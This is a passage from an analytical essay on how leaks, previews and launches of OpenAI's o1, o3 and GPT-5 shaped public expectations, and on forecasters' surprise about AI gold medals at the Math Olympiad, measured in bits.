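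The report also gave the public its first real clues about the method. Strawberry involved a special kind of post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. One source compared it to Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a 2022 Stanford method in which a model improves by creating its own training data. Reuters could not find out how close Strawberry was to release, but four people who had heard OpenAI's pitch said the company had been privately telling developers and other outsiders that it was about to release much better reasoning technology.

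That week's news also included the Bloomberg report on the staff meeting, where OpenAI's leaders had said they were "on the cusp" of the second level, which they called "reasoners." Axios, writing two months before the launch, was unimpressed. It pointed out that eight months after the Q* story, OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, which combined text and images in new ways, and that human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon."

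In early August Altman posted a photo of strawberries in a garden. An anonymous account called iruletheworldmo then wrote "welcome to level two," and Altman replied "amazing tbh." DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024) describes the wave of speculation this exchange set off. Altman's hints supported the code name, which Reuters had already published, but they contained no facts about the model or its release. They also made the anonymous account look better informed than it was. The account soon announced that GPT-5 would launch the next day, a prediction covered in I Like Kill Nerds' *Allegedly GPT-5 is launching tomorrow* (2024), but GPT-5 launched a year later.

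Later that month, The Information published the first report of a target date, saying that researchers wanted to launch Strawberry as part of a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, "as soon as this fall." Strawberry could write programs and solve math problems it had not seen before. With extra time to "think," it could also answer less technical questions, and staff had shown it solving Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. According to excerpts in a LessWrong post about The Information's coverage, OpenAI had shown the technology to US national security officials over the summer. The company was also using a larger version to produce training data for its next flagship model. It wasn't clear whether the smaller chatbot version would be good enough to launch that year.

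By September 10, The Information expected the launch within two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024). Strawberry would take 10 to 20 seconds to consider each question, would handle only text at first, and would appear as a separate option in ChatGPT with message limits. Early testers had mixed opinions, and some thought its answers were only slightly better than GPT-4o's and not worth the wait, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to launch new logic-focused AI model Strawberry soon*. Bloomberg then reported that the release could come that week, and it did.

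The table sets out what each step told the public about the model.

| Date | Step | Existence | Method | Performance | Launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2023 | Jimmy Apples post | No project named | Nothing | "AGI," which was false | Nothing |
| November 16, 2023 | Altman at APEC | Hint of a recent advance | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| November 22, 2023 | Reuters on Q* | Q* named | Vast computing resources | Grade-school math | Nothing |
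| November 22, 2023 | The Information on Q* | Q* and its researchers named | Related project gave models more time to answer | New math problems | Nothing |
| Late November 2023 | The Verge and Platformer | Letter denied, Q* not denied | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| July 12, 2024 | Reuters on Strawberry | Strawberry linked to Q* | Special post-training, similar to STaR | Hard science and math questions in demonstrations | Unknown |
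| August 2024 | The Information | Chatbot version planned | Extra time to think | Math, programming and word puzzles | As soon as the fall |
| September 10, 2024 | The Information | Product described | 10 to 20 seconds of thinking | Mixed verdicts from testers | Within two weeks |
| September 12, 2024 | Launch of o1-preview | Official name | Reinforcement learning on a chain of thought | Full set of scores | That day |

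### What was left for launch day

Someone who had read all of this already knew before September 12 that the model existed. If she trusted the September 10 report and thought each of the next fourteen days equally likely, the exact launch date still carried 3.8 bits of surprise, but a launch by the end of the month carried almost none.

Performance was different. No earlier report had included a score on a named test, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) published dozens. Later models have long since overtaken them, but at the time the jump from GPT-4o was large:

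| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard high school math exam | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition math problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

The percentages are for a single attempt at each question. On AIME, o1's score rose to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93 percent when it used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers.

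The last column describes the full o1, which OpenAI did not release until December. OpenAI launched the preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, that day, so the post was also an advance announcement of the full model. Customers could check the preview's 44.6 percent on the math exam themselves, but they had to rely on OpenAI's report for the full model's 74.4 percent.

The post also included two graphs that no leak had described. Both showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, one against the computing used in training and the other against the computing the model used to think about its answers. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computing axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied the computing by the same factor, and more thinking quickly became expensive. Still, the second graph suggested a way to improve models without making them bigger or finding more text to train them on.

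Readers of The Information already knew that Strawberry did better with extra time, but not that the gains were this regular. This regularity matters more for predicting future models than any single score. Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, considered it the main point of the release. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said he had wondered beforehand whether people would notice the graph and was surprised that so many did. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, thought OpenAI had probably understood the pattern for some time while outside scientists were only now catching up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers*.

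The launch also helped explain the testers' mixed opinions. In OpenAI's own comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some writing tasks. Brown said publicly that a quick answer from GPT-4o was sometimes the better choice. Testers who mostly asked everyday questions could easily have found the new model slow and only slightly better. Their opinions may well have been fair, but anyone who used them to predict the math scores would have been badly surprised two days later.

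OpenAI kept some of the method secret. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Insiders had little left to learn about the model itself by then. METR had had access for nine days, and the officials who saw the summer demonstration had known about it for longer. But Brown described a big internal debate about whether the public would be impressed by the math or disappointed that the model wasn't better at everything.

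### How the 2023 reports look now

The Information had named the right people. *OpenAI o1 Contributions*, the company's credits page for the model, lists Sutskever among the "foundational contributors" and Pachocki and Sidor among the project's leaders. Altman later wrote in *Jakub and Szymon* that Pachocki and Sidor, with Sutskever and Lukasz Kaiser, drove the first ideas behind the "reasoning breakthrough."

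Reuters had also reported that a team called "Math Gen" had merged with another group to form an "AI scientist" team. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* confirms that MathGen existed and describes it as instrumental to the company's reasoning models. Hunter Lightman worked on it, and was later one of the o1 researchers on the Sequoia podcast. The merger is less certain, because another OpenAI researcher told Scientific American much later that he was on a team called MathGen, though the team may have kept its name after merging.

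The clue about giving a model more time to answer was the best guide to the method. Some outsiders saw its importance in November 2023, but their guesses also included tree search, in which a program explores many sequences of moves, and Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning that the name Q* seemed to suggest. OpenAI's description of o1 mentions neither. Brown said on the podcast that useful behavior, such as noticing a mistake and trying another approach, appeared almost by itself once the model could think for longer.

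A patient reader could have come fairly close to working out what Q* was from public research alone. In May 2023, OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step in a math solution. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* drew on papers like this one, and its judgment has held up better than most of the coverage. It argued that Q* was unlikely to be a threat to humanity or the decisive step to AGI, but might be an important step toward general reasoning.

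The report of "grade-school math" was probably accurate for an early system, but it was a poor guide to the final product. Readers who focused on the level of the problems had little reason to be impressed, since a calculator can do arithmetic. The researchers were excited because the system could solve problems it hadn't seen, and they expected it to improve. Ten months after the report, o1 did well on an exam meant for the best high school students in the country.

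Brown said o1 took years of research, much of which failed, which doesn't fit well with the impression of a sudden discovery. Still, one moment convinced people. Lightman remembered a model that beat all the team's specialized math systems and, when it got stuck, wrote that it had made a mistake and should step back. He had not expected a language model to do that. Neither he nor Brown dated the moment, so it may or may not be the advance Altman had in mind at the summit. Akkaya said that success had not been obvious to her "for the longest time," so even people at OpenAI would have given quite different probabilities of success in 2023.

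OpenAI has never officially said that o1 is Q*. It very likely is, given the July 2024 Reuters report, The Information's reporting, the overlap in people and the similar abilities.

### No usable forecasts

No surviving forecast from these months is good enough to measure how much each report changed people's probability estimates. The closest are on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions any user can write.

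Traders on Manifold's *Is OpenAI's Q\* real?* bet on whether OpenAI had the model Reuters described, with the abilities it reported. Some time after o1 launched, the market stood at 87 percent and was still unresolved. Without prices from November 2023 or July 2024, that figure can't show how the leaks affected traders' expectations. It mostly reflects how sure traders were that the market's creator would accept o1 as Q\*.

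Manifold's *Will OpenAI Release a Chatbot Using the Q\* Algorithm in 2024* had a similar problem. It resolved "no," although o1 had launched in September, because OpenAI never used the name Q\*. One trader argued unsuccessfully that the question was about what powered the chatbot, not what the company called it. Scoring forecasters by that result would penalize the people who had understood the situation best.

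Manifold's *Which model will OpenAI announce first, GPT-5 or Strawberry?* gave Strawberry a 78 percent chance, but only after Strawberry had come out. The question counted only if OpenAI announced both models before March 2025, and this condition confused several traders into selling. Around the time of o1's launch, a busier market, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, gave a 62 percent chance that GPT-5 would be out before March 2025. GPT-5 came out about five months after that deadline. Traders were evidently paying more attention to the next numbered model than to the one about to appear.

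People can mistake the cause of even a clear price move. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander first attributed a jump on one prediction market to Strawberry, then noticed that the timing was wrong and that the cause was a Google DeepMind result from July.

Some LessWrong comments on The Information's August articles do survive. One reader called the articles the biggest update in many months toward advanced AI arriving sooner. Another saw little reason to update, because everyone knew that laboratories were experimenting with AI-generated training data, and a third thought the news was "mostly priced in." Someone replied that people had known about the experiments but not that they were succeeding. None of them gave probabilities from before and after the articles, so their surprise can't be measured in bits, but they plainly disagreed about which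 claim the articles had confirmed.

### Judging an anonymous report

Readers of a report like the one about the letter usually ask first whether the source had something to gain, and in November 2023 nearly everyone did. Synthedia's *What is OpenAI's Q\*?* listed the beneficiaries within days: former board members could justify the firing, people worried about AI could call for a pause, enthusiasts could promise great benefits, news sites could keep a popular story going, and OpenAI could look far ahead of its competitors while it sought a higher valuation. Some of the people who denied the letter also had an interest, because they were close to a board that was defending its reputation.

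A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it benefits from it, though it may still be true. That person might make the claim whether or not it is true, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Synthedia suspected that Q* would prove less important than it was portrayed to be. It was right about the threat to humanity, but a reader who dismissed the whole story because of the motives behind it would have missed the beginnings of o1. Specific details make a story stronger evidence because they are risky to invent. The Information's sources gave names and a research history that later records could confirm or contradict.

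Repetition is harder to spot. The day after the Reuters report, Hetzner (2023) retold it for Fortune in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, with no new sources, and misdescribed the letter to the board as "sent by the board." Reuters had also written that, according to one source, executive Mira Murati acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said she had only told staff about media stories, without confirming them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q\* That Led To Sam Altman's Ouster* distorted the report further by saying Murati had told staff that the letter led to Altman's dismissal.

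By September 2024, some accounts no longer mentioned the doubts. SiliconANGLE's article about the coming launch stated as fact that Strawberry had been one of the main reasons for Altman's removal, although three outlets had reported otherwise ten months earlier.

Retelling a leak adds no evidence, however many people publish it. In the earlier example, one leak should raise the reader's probability from 0.10 to 0.47. If she mistakes a copy of it for a second independent report, she will raise it to 0.88. The denials may not be independent either. The Verge, Platformer and The Messenger each did their own reporting, but all their sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the outlets shared any.

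People remember the Jimmy Apples post because a real project turned up two months later, but fewer remember the rumors that were wrong. The strawberry account promised GPT-5 for the next day, and a rumor quoted on Manifold had GPT-5 coming in September or October 2024 and the reasoning model in November. In January 2025, when another rumor held that OpenAI was on the brink of superintelligence, Altman himself told people to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

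Some accounts will build impressive prediction records by chance alone. If a launch will happen in one of the next 20 weeks and 400 accounts each pick a week at random, about 20 of them will be right. If they all guess again for the next launch, about one account will be right both times, and it will probably gain a lot of followers. The only protection is to record all of an account's predictions when it makes them, including those that turn out wrong. This matters more now that rumor accounts have large audiences. One of them, TestingCatalog, had 73,000 followers in August 2026, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026), which called the rumor mill "noisy and sometimes wrong."

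Insiders can also mistake a coincidence for a leak. In 2024 a popular way to expose chatbots' weaknesses was to ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry." Many people later assumed that OpenAI had named its project after the question. Brown said that the researchers were already using the code name when they saw the question spreading, and they worried that someone had leaked the name. As far as they could tell, it was a coincidence. Lightman believed that somebody had needed a code name while someone in the room was eating strawberries.

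## Announcements in stages: o3 and GPT-5

Reporters and anonymous accounts largely decided when the public learned about o1. OpenAI controlled more of the timing for o3 and GPT-5. It published test scores for o3 almost four months before customers could use the model, and most of the surprise came with those scores. Hints and leaks about GPT-5 built up over a longer period, and when it launched on August 7, 2025, many people were disappointed because they had expected so much.

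### The December preview of o3

OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024, in the last of twelve livestreams. The name had leaked only the day before, when The Information reported that OpenAI was preparing a reasoning model called o3. That night Altman posted a clue, "should have said oh oh oh." The programmer Simon Willison, who kept a minute-by-minute record in *Live blog* (2024), had mostly ignored the rumors because he couldn't tell inside information from hype, and knew only that people expected either o3 or a GPT-4.5. A few minutes before the start, OpenAI confirmed it was o3 by titling the stream "Early evals for OpenAI o3," which suggested to Willison that he wouldn't get a new model to try.

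Knowing the name was little help in guessing the scores:

| Test | Earlier models | o3 preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, high school math exam | o1, 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science | o1, 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | o1, 1,891 | 2,727 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | o1, up to 32% | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| FrontierMath, advanced math | GPT-4 and Gemini, under 2% | just over 25% |

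In the December chart, o1 scored 83.3 percent on the AIME. That matches its September score from taking the most common of 64 answers, so the chart probably didn't show single attempts.

The results in the last two rows caused most of the excitement. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of inputs and outputs. People find the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 percent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. ARC Prize had tested o3 before the stream, so it knew the result in advance, but it still called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do.

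ARC Prize also gave reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75 percent of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. At the prices ARC Prize later used, the lower-scoring run cost about $26 a puzzle. The higher-scoring run used 172 times as much computing and cost about $4,560 a puzzle, while people had solved the puzzles for roughly $5 each. A combination of cheap programs from a public competition could already reach 81 percent on another hidden set of puzzles, so the test was becoming less useful as a measure.

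FrontierMath consists of very hard, unpublished math problems, on which earlier models scored under 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad recalls being "really freaked out" by o3's score of 25 percent. The next day he asked Elliot Glazer about the result. Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, was also shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the Olympiad.

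### What customers got in April

Altman ended the stream by saying that a smaller model, o3-mini, would launch around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that." The full model launched on April 16, 2025, and OpenAI confirmed that it was not the model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that, unlike the preview model, the launched version could handle images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had no direct training on ARC-AGI. It also used less computing per answer.

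| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Launched version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 41% on the low setting, 53% on medium |
| FrontierMath | just over 25% | about 10% |

ARC Prize gave no official score for the highest setting because the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82 percent of those right, but they were probably the easier ones. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, the released version of o3 scored under 3 percent. In December, ARC Prize had guessed that the preview model might score under 30 percent on that test.

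Epoch published its FrontierMath result two days after the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Part of the gap between that result and OpenAI's 25 percent had been visible since December. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said then that the 25 percent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings," according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI also published a lower score at the time, which matched what Epoch later found. Epoch thought OpenAI might also have given the model better supporting software, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch used.

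Whether the April release was disappointing depends on what people had taken from the December preview. OpenAI had a system in December that could score 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which was still true in April. But many viewers had also concluded that they would soon be able to use such a system, and they were wrong. A customer who had missed the preview and knew only o1's 32 percent could have found 53 percent impressive, as it was the best result ARC Prize had seen from a publicly available model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote about both models in *GPT-5*, recalls that the December scores were far beyond what people had anticipated and describes the rollout as "underwhelming relative to these sky-high December expectations."

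The hope of an easy Olympiad gold was a different kind of mistake, which came from reading too much into a real score. OpenAI reported that o3-mini could solve 32 percent of FrontierMath when allowed to run Python code. Yet in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the former medalist found the model somewhat worse at competition problems than he had been in ninth grade. FrontierMath problems require an answer that a computer can check, such as a whole number, while Olympiad problems require a proof. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems needed less creativity than they seemed to. Glazer replied that OpenAI's scores came from much longer reasoning than users could get, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Both explanations could be partly right.

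Scores can also change on launch day. In September 2026, OpenAI gave reporters a draft that listed GPT-6 Astra at 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test, but the published post listed 99.99 percent. Fortune (2026) also found that one of the post's scores for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83 within about a day.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

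When OpenAI showed its FrontierMath score, most viewers didn't know that the company had paid for the test. Epoch had introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave that permission shortly before the o3 preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public only with the preview.

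Outsiders didn't learn about OpenAI's access to the problems until January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing and for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

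OpenAI's access to the solutions makes o3's high score weaker evidence of a real advance in math, because the score becomes easier to explain without one, though access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them. Suppose a viewer in December thought it equally likely that o3 was or wasn't such an advance, and thought a score of 25 percent was ten times as likely if it was than if it wasn't. Her probability that it was an advance should have risen to 0.91. If the news about access then persuaded her that the score was only four times as likely, her probability should have fallen to 0.80. She would have been very surprised at the preview and less surprised, in the other direction, a month later, without learning anything new about the model itself.

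### Eight months of hints about GPT-5

The day after the o3 preview, the Wall Street Journal published a discouraging report about GPT-5. According to excerpts in *GPT 5*, a running chronicle of news about the model, the project was code-named Orion and had already taken more than 18 months. Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and each time the results fell short of researchers' hopes. Wildeford later repeated a rumor that OpenAI had considered using the name "GPT-5" for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but decided that none of them was good enough.

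Altman's public remarks, by contrast, encouraged high expectations. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Shortly before the GPT-5 livestream, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars, and the post got almost six million views. On the stream he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything." Days after the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, collected these remarks in *GPT-5*. He thought people might have accepted a modest improvement if Altman had not "kept hinting at the moon."

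By launch day, GPT-5's release date was less of a mystery than its capabilities. Press leaks, Altman's posts and a podcast appearance had raised the odds of a launch by August 10 to 75 percent, according to *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The economist Daniel Björkegren notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) that one market on the launch week began to move only four days ahead, while information about the size of the improvement had been trickling out for months. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), which the news outlet Puck published on launch day, already described an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to small upgrades. Anyone who gave this reporting more weight than Altman's Death Star post had good reason to expect a modest improvement.

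### An hour on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket had been betting on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. On launch day OpenAI's odds fell from 75 to 14 percent within an hour, as Marcus reports, and Google gained most of the difference. The drop looked like a judgment that GPT-5 had failed.

The contract depended only on which company had the highest text score on LMArena at noon on August 31, according to the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* LMArena is a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rules specified the ranking without "style control," an adjustment for features such as length and formatting. On that ranking, GPT-5 had 1,462 points soon after launch, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471. Wildeford saw GPT-5 slightly ahead on the same site, probably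 because he was looking at the adjusted ranking. If the contract had used that ranking, OpenAI's odds might well have risen that day.

Google won the bet, and Accrue lists its contract at 100 percent. If the prices were fair probabilities, OpenAI's defeat would have carried 2 bits of surprise just before the odds fell and only 0.22 bits an hour later. So nearly all of the traders' surprise came on launch day. They had clearly expected GPT-5 to do better with LMArena's visitors. We can't tell from their losses how they would have rated it at programming or mathematics, or whether they thought it greatly improved on GPT-4.

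### GPT-4 or the rumors as the baseline

GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, which launched in March 2023. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using tests that people cared about in each period.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of tests. A New Scientist article said that on many tests, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that the New Scientist writer, when asked which tests, named two. One was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on which GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86. GPT-5 could have added at most 14 points, so it could not have matched the earlier 42-point gain however good it was.

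People who judged GPT-5 against the rumors were much harsher. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. He had expected the model to keep the weaknesses of earlier ones, so its mistakes didn't surprise him. But he was surprised that OpenAI called it GPT-5, because he had thought the company would save that name for something remarkable. The pseudonymous blogger theahura, in *Tech Things*, admitted expecting a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and summed up GPT-5 as "basically GPT-4, but better."

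These verdicts are compatible, because models released in between had already covered much of the distance from GPT-4. Anyone who had used o1 and o3 had already experienced part of the surprise in September 2024, December 2024 and April 2025. In retrospect, Wildeford thought o1 would have been the best model to call GPT-5. The technology analyst Benedict Evans also attributed the backlash to the number 5 and OpenAI's own statements, and thought the models were still progressing steadily (Evans, 2025).

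Wildeford wrote that GPT-5 was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. His verdict carries extra weight because he had predicted the time horizon METR would find for the model. His forecast was 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90 percent range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR found 2 hours and 17 minutes. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033.

Even so, he learned something from the launch. After the o3 preview, some people thought that reinforcement learning might bring extremely fast progress during 2025. If they were right, GPT-5 should have been a leap, so its ordinary result was strong evidence against that idea. One of his readers added that a result on trend should also make a forecaster less uncertain about when AGI will arrive, even if the average date stays the same.

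Some of the anger was about OpenAI withdrawing older models when it launched GPT-5, not about what GPT-5 could do, so a forecaster who predicted every test score correctly could still have missed it. About 3,000 people successfully petitioned to get one of the older models back. Altman called the sudden withdrawal a mistake, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him later saying that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release.

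Many people took the disappointment as a sign that AI progress was slowing, but Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

### Staging news for suspense or surprise

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's *Suspense and Surprise* offers a way to think about such schedules. In their model, a sender who can't change the truth decides how to reveal it over a fixed number of periods to an audience that updates its beliefs correctly. The audience enjoys either suspense or surprise. Suspense is the standard deviation of the next period's belief, so it is high when the audience's belief may be about to change a lot. Surprise is the size of a change in belief that has just happened.

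Suppose a new model has an even chance of being a major leap, and the developer has two dates, a preview and a launch, after which everyone knows the answer. If the preview reveals everything or nothing, there is a single jump of 0.5, so suspense and surprise each total 0.5. A preview that reveals part of the answer does better on both:

| The preview moves belief to | Total suspense | Expected total surprise |
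|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The second row is best for suspense. The expected squared movement adds up to the same total under any schedule, and suspense takes its square root at each date, so dividing the movement equally among the dates creates the most suspense. The third row is best for surprise and leaves more of the change for launch day. With many dates, the best schedule for suspense mostly makes the audience a little surer each time, with a small risk of a sharp reversal. Under the best schedule for surprise, the audience's beliefs swing back and forth more and sometimes become less certain than before.

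OpenAI's behavior fits the model only loosely. A company wants to attract customers and investors more than to entertain people. The model also requires the sender to commit to a schedule that the audience knows. Altman could post a picture of the Death Star no matter what OpenAI had built, and nobody outside the company knew how good an AI model had to be before he would post one.

The rule about expected evidence implies that no announcement schedule can raise a rational audience's belief on average. Suppose a reader gives GPT-5 a 30 percent chance of being a major leap. She thinks OpenAI would be 90 percent likely to post a dramatic teaser if it were, and 60 percent likely if it weren't. A teaser should raise her belief to about 39 percent, and silence should lower it to about 10 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, is still 30 percent.

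Suppose another reader also starts at 30 percent but thinks OpenAI would post such a teaser only 10 percent of the time for an ordinary model. The teaser raises his belief to 79 percent. If OpenAI really behaves as the first reader thinks, hype raises his belief from 30 to 56 percent on average, counting the times when no teaser appears. If both readers see the teaser and the model turns out to be ordinary, he gets 2.28 bits of surprise at launch and the first reader gets 0.72.

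A developer can sometimes gain from teasing a rational audience too, by changing what people do while their average belief stays the same. Suppose an investor also starts with a 0.30 probability of a major leap and will invest only if it reaches 0.50. With no news, she never invests. If the developer always teases a major leap and teases an ordinary model 43 percent of the time, a teaser raises her probability to 0.50. Teasers then appear 60 percent of the time, and she invests each time. But this works only if she is sure the developer will keep to the 43 percent. A developer that is free to tease every model will probably do so, and then a teaser should not change her estimate.

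## One result, several degrees of surprise: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Few of the people who were surprised by o3 or disappointed by GPT-5 had written down a probability beforehand. Many people had done so for AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), some more than three years before OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

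The Olympiad is the leading math contest for high school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and must write full proofs. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five problems within those limits and failed the sixth, scoring 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, and Google followed on Monday. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medalists to grade each of its proofs. In posts reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI also said it wouldn't release a model this good at math for several months. The public therefore learned of the ability long before any launch.

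### Which gold medal?

The forecasters weren't all answering the same question. The IMO Grand Challenge had the strictest wording. It asked for an AI that reads and answers each problem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the AI had to be open source before the first day of the contest. OpenAI and Google wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept their models private. In *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, some people suggested relaxing the rules. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician involved in the challenge, replied that its intent was "absolutely" to require both Lean and open source.

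Polymarket's 2025 contract seemed to pay out if "any AI gets a gold medal," but the outcome depended on the Grand Challenge and a similar prize called AIMO. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the contract's trades, lists "yes" shares selling for a tenth of a cent. Anyone who read that price as the probability of a gold-medal score would calculate 10 bits of surprise when an AI achieved one.

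Two Metaculus questions set their own conditions. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required an open-source winner, and *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) required a language model that the public could use. A third Metaculus question, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), on the AIMO prize, listed the median forecasts for both shortly before the contest.

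| Median forecast | Early 2025 | July 4, 2025 | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI wins gold | April 7, 2026 | June 21, 2026 | August 15, 2026 |
| Publicly available language model wins gold | December 1, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | July 7, 2026 |

Both median dates moved later after two AI models had scored gold. The 2025 contest had passed without a winner that met the conditions, and the next contest was a year away. These medians can't be used to measure surprise at the July scores, because the events they describe hadn't happened.

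### The forecasts in bits

Other forecasts fit the July result much better. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who often disagree about the pace of AI, each gave a probability that an AI would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within the challenge's time limits, but Yudkowsky had explicitly dropped the condition that it be open source. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his own probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky's at 16 percent or more.

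A 2022 tournament asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict the year AI would win gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3 percent probability and the AI experts gave it 8.6 percent.

Manifold had two relevant play-money markets. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* followed the bet and would resolve to yes if Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 contest. It accepted proofs in Lean or ordinary language, but required reliable publications to report the result within a month.

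| Knower | Date of forecast | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.44 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 3.64 bits |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.54 bits |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 2.64 bits |
| Manifold, market on the bet | Early 2022 | 40% | 1.32 bits |
| Manifold, market on the bet | Early 2025 | 82% | 0.29 bits |
| Manifold, 2025 contest only | July 1, 2025 | 44% | 1.18 bits |
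| Manifold, market on the bet | July 12, 2025 | 45% | 1.15 bits |
| Manifold, market on the bet | After OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 0.10 bits |

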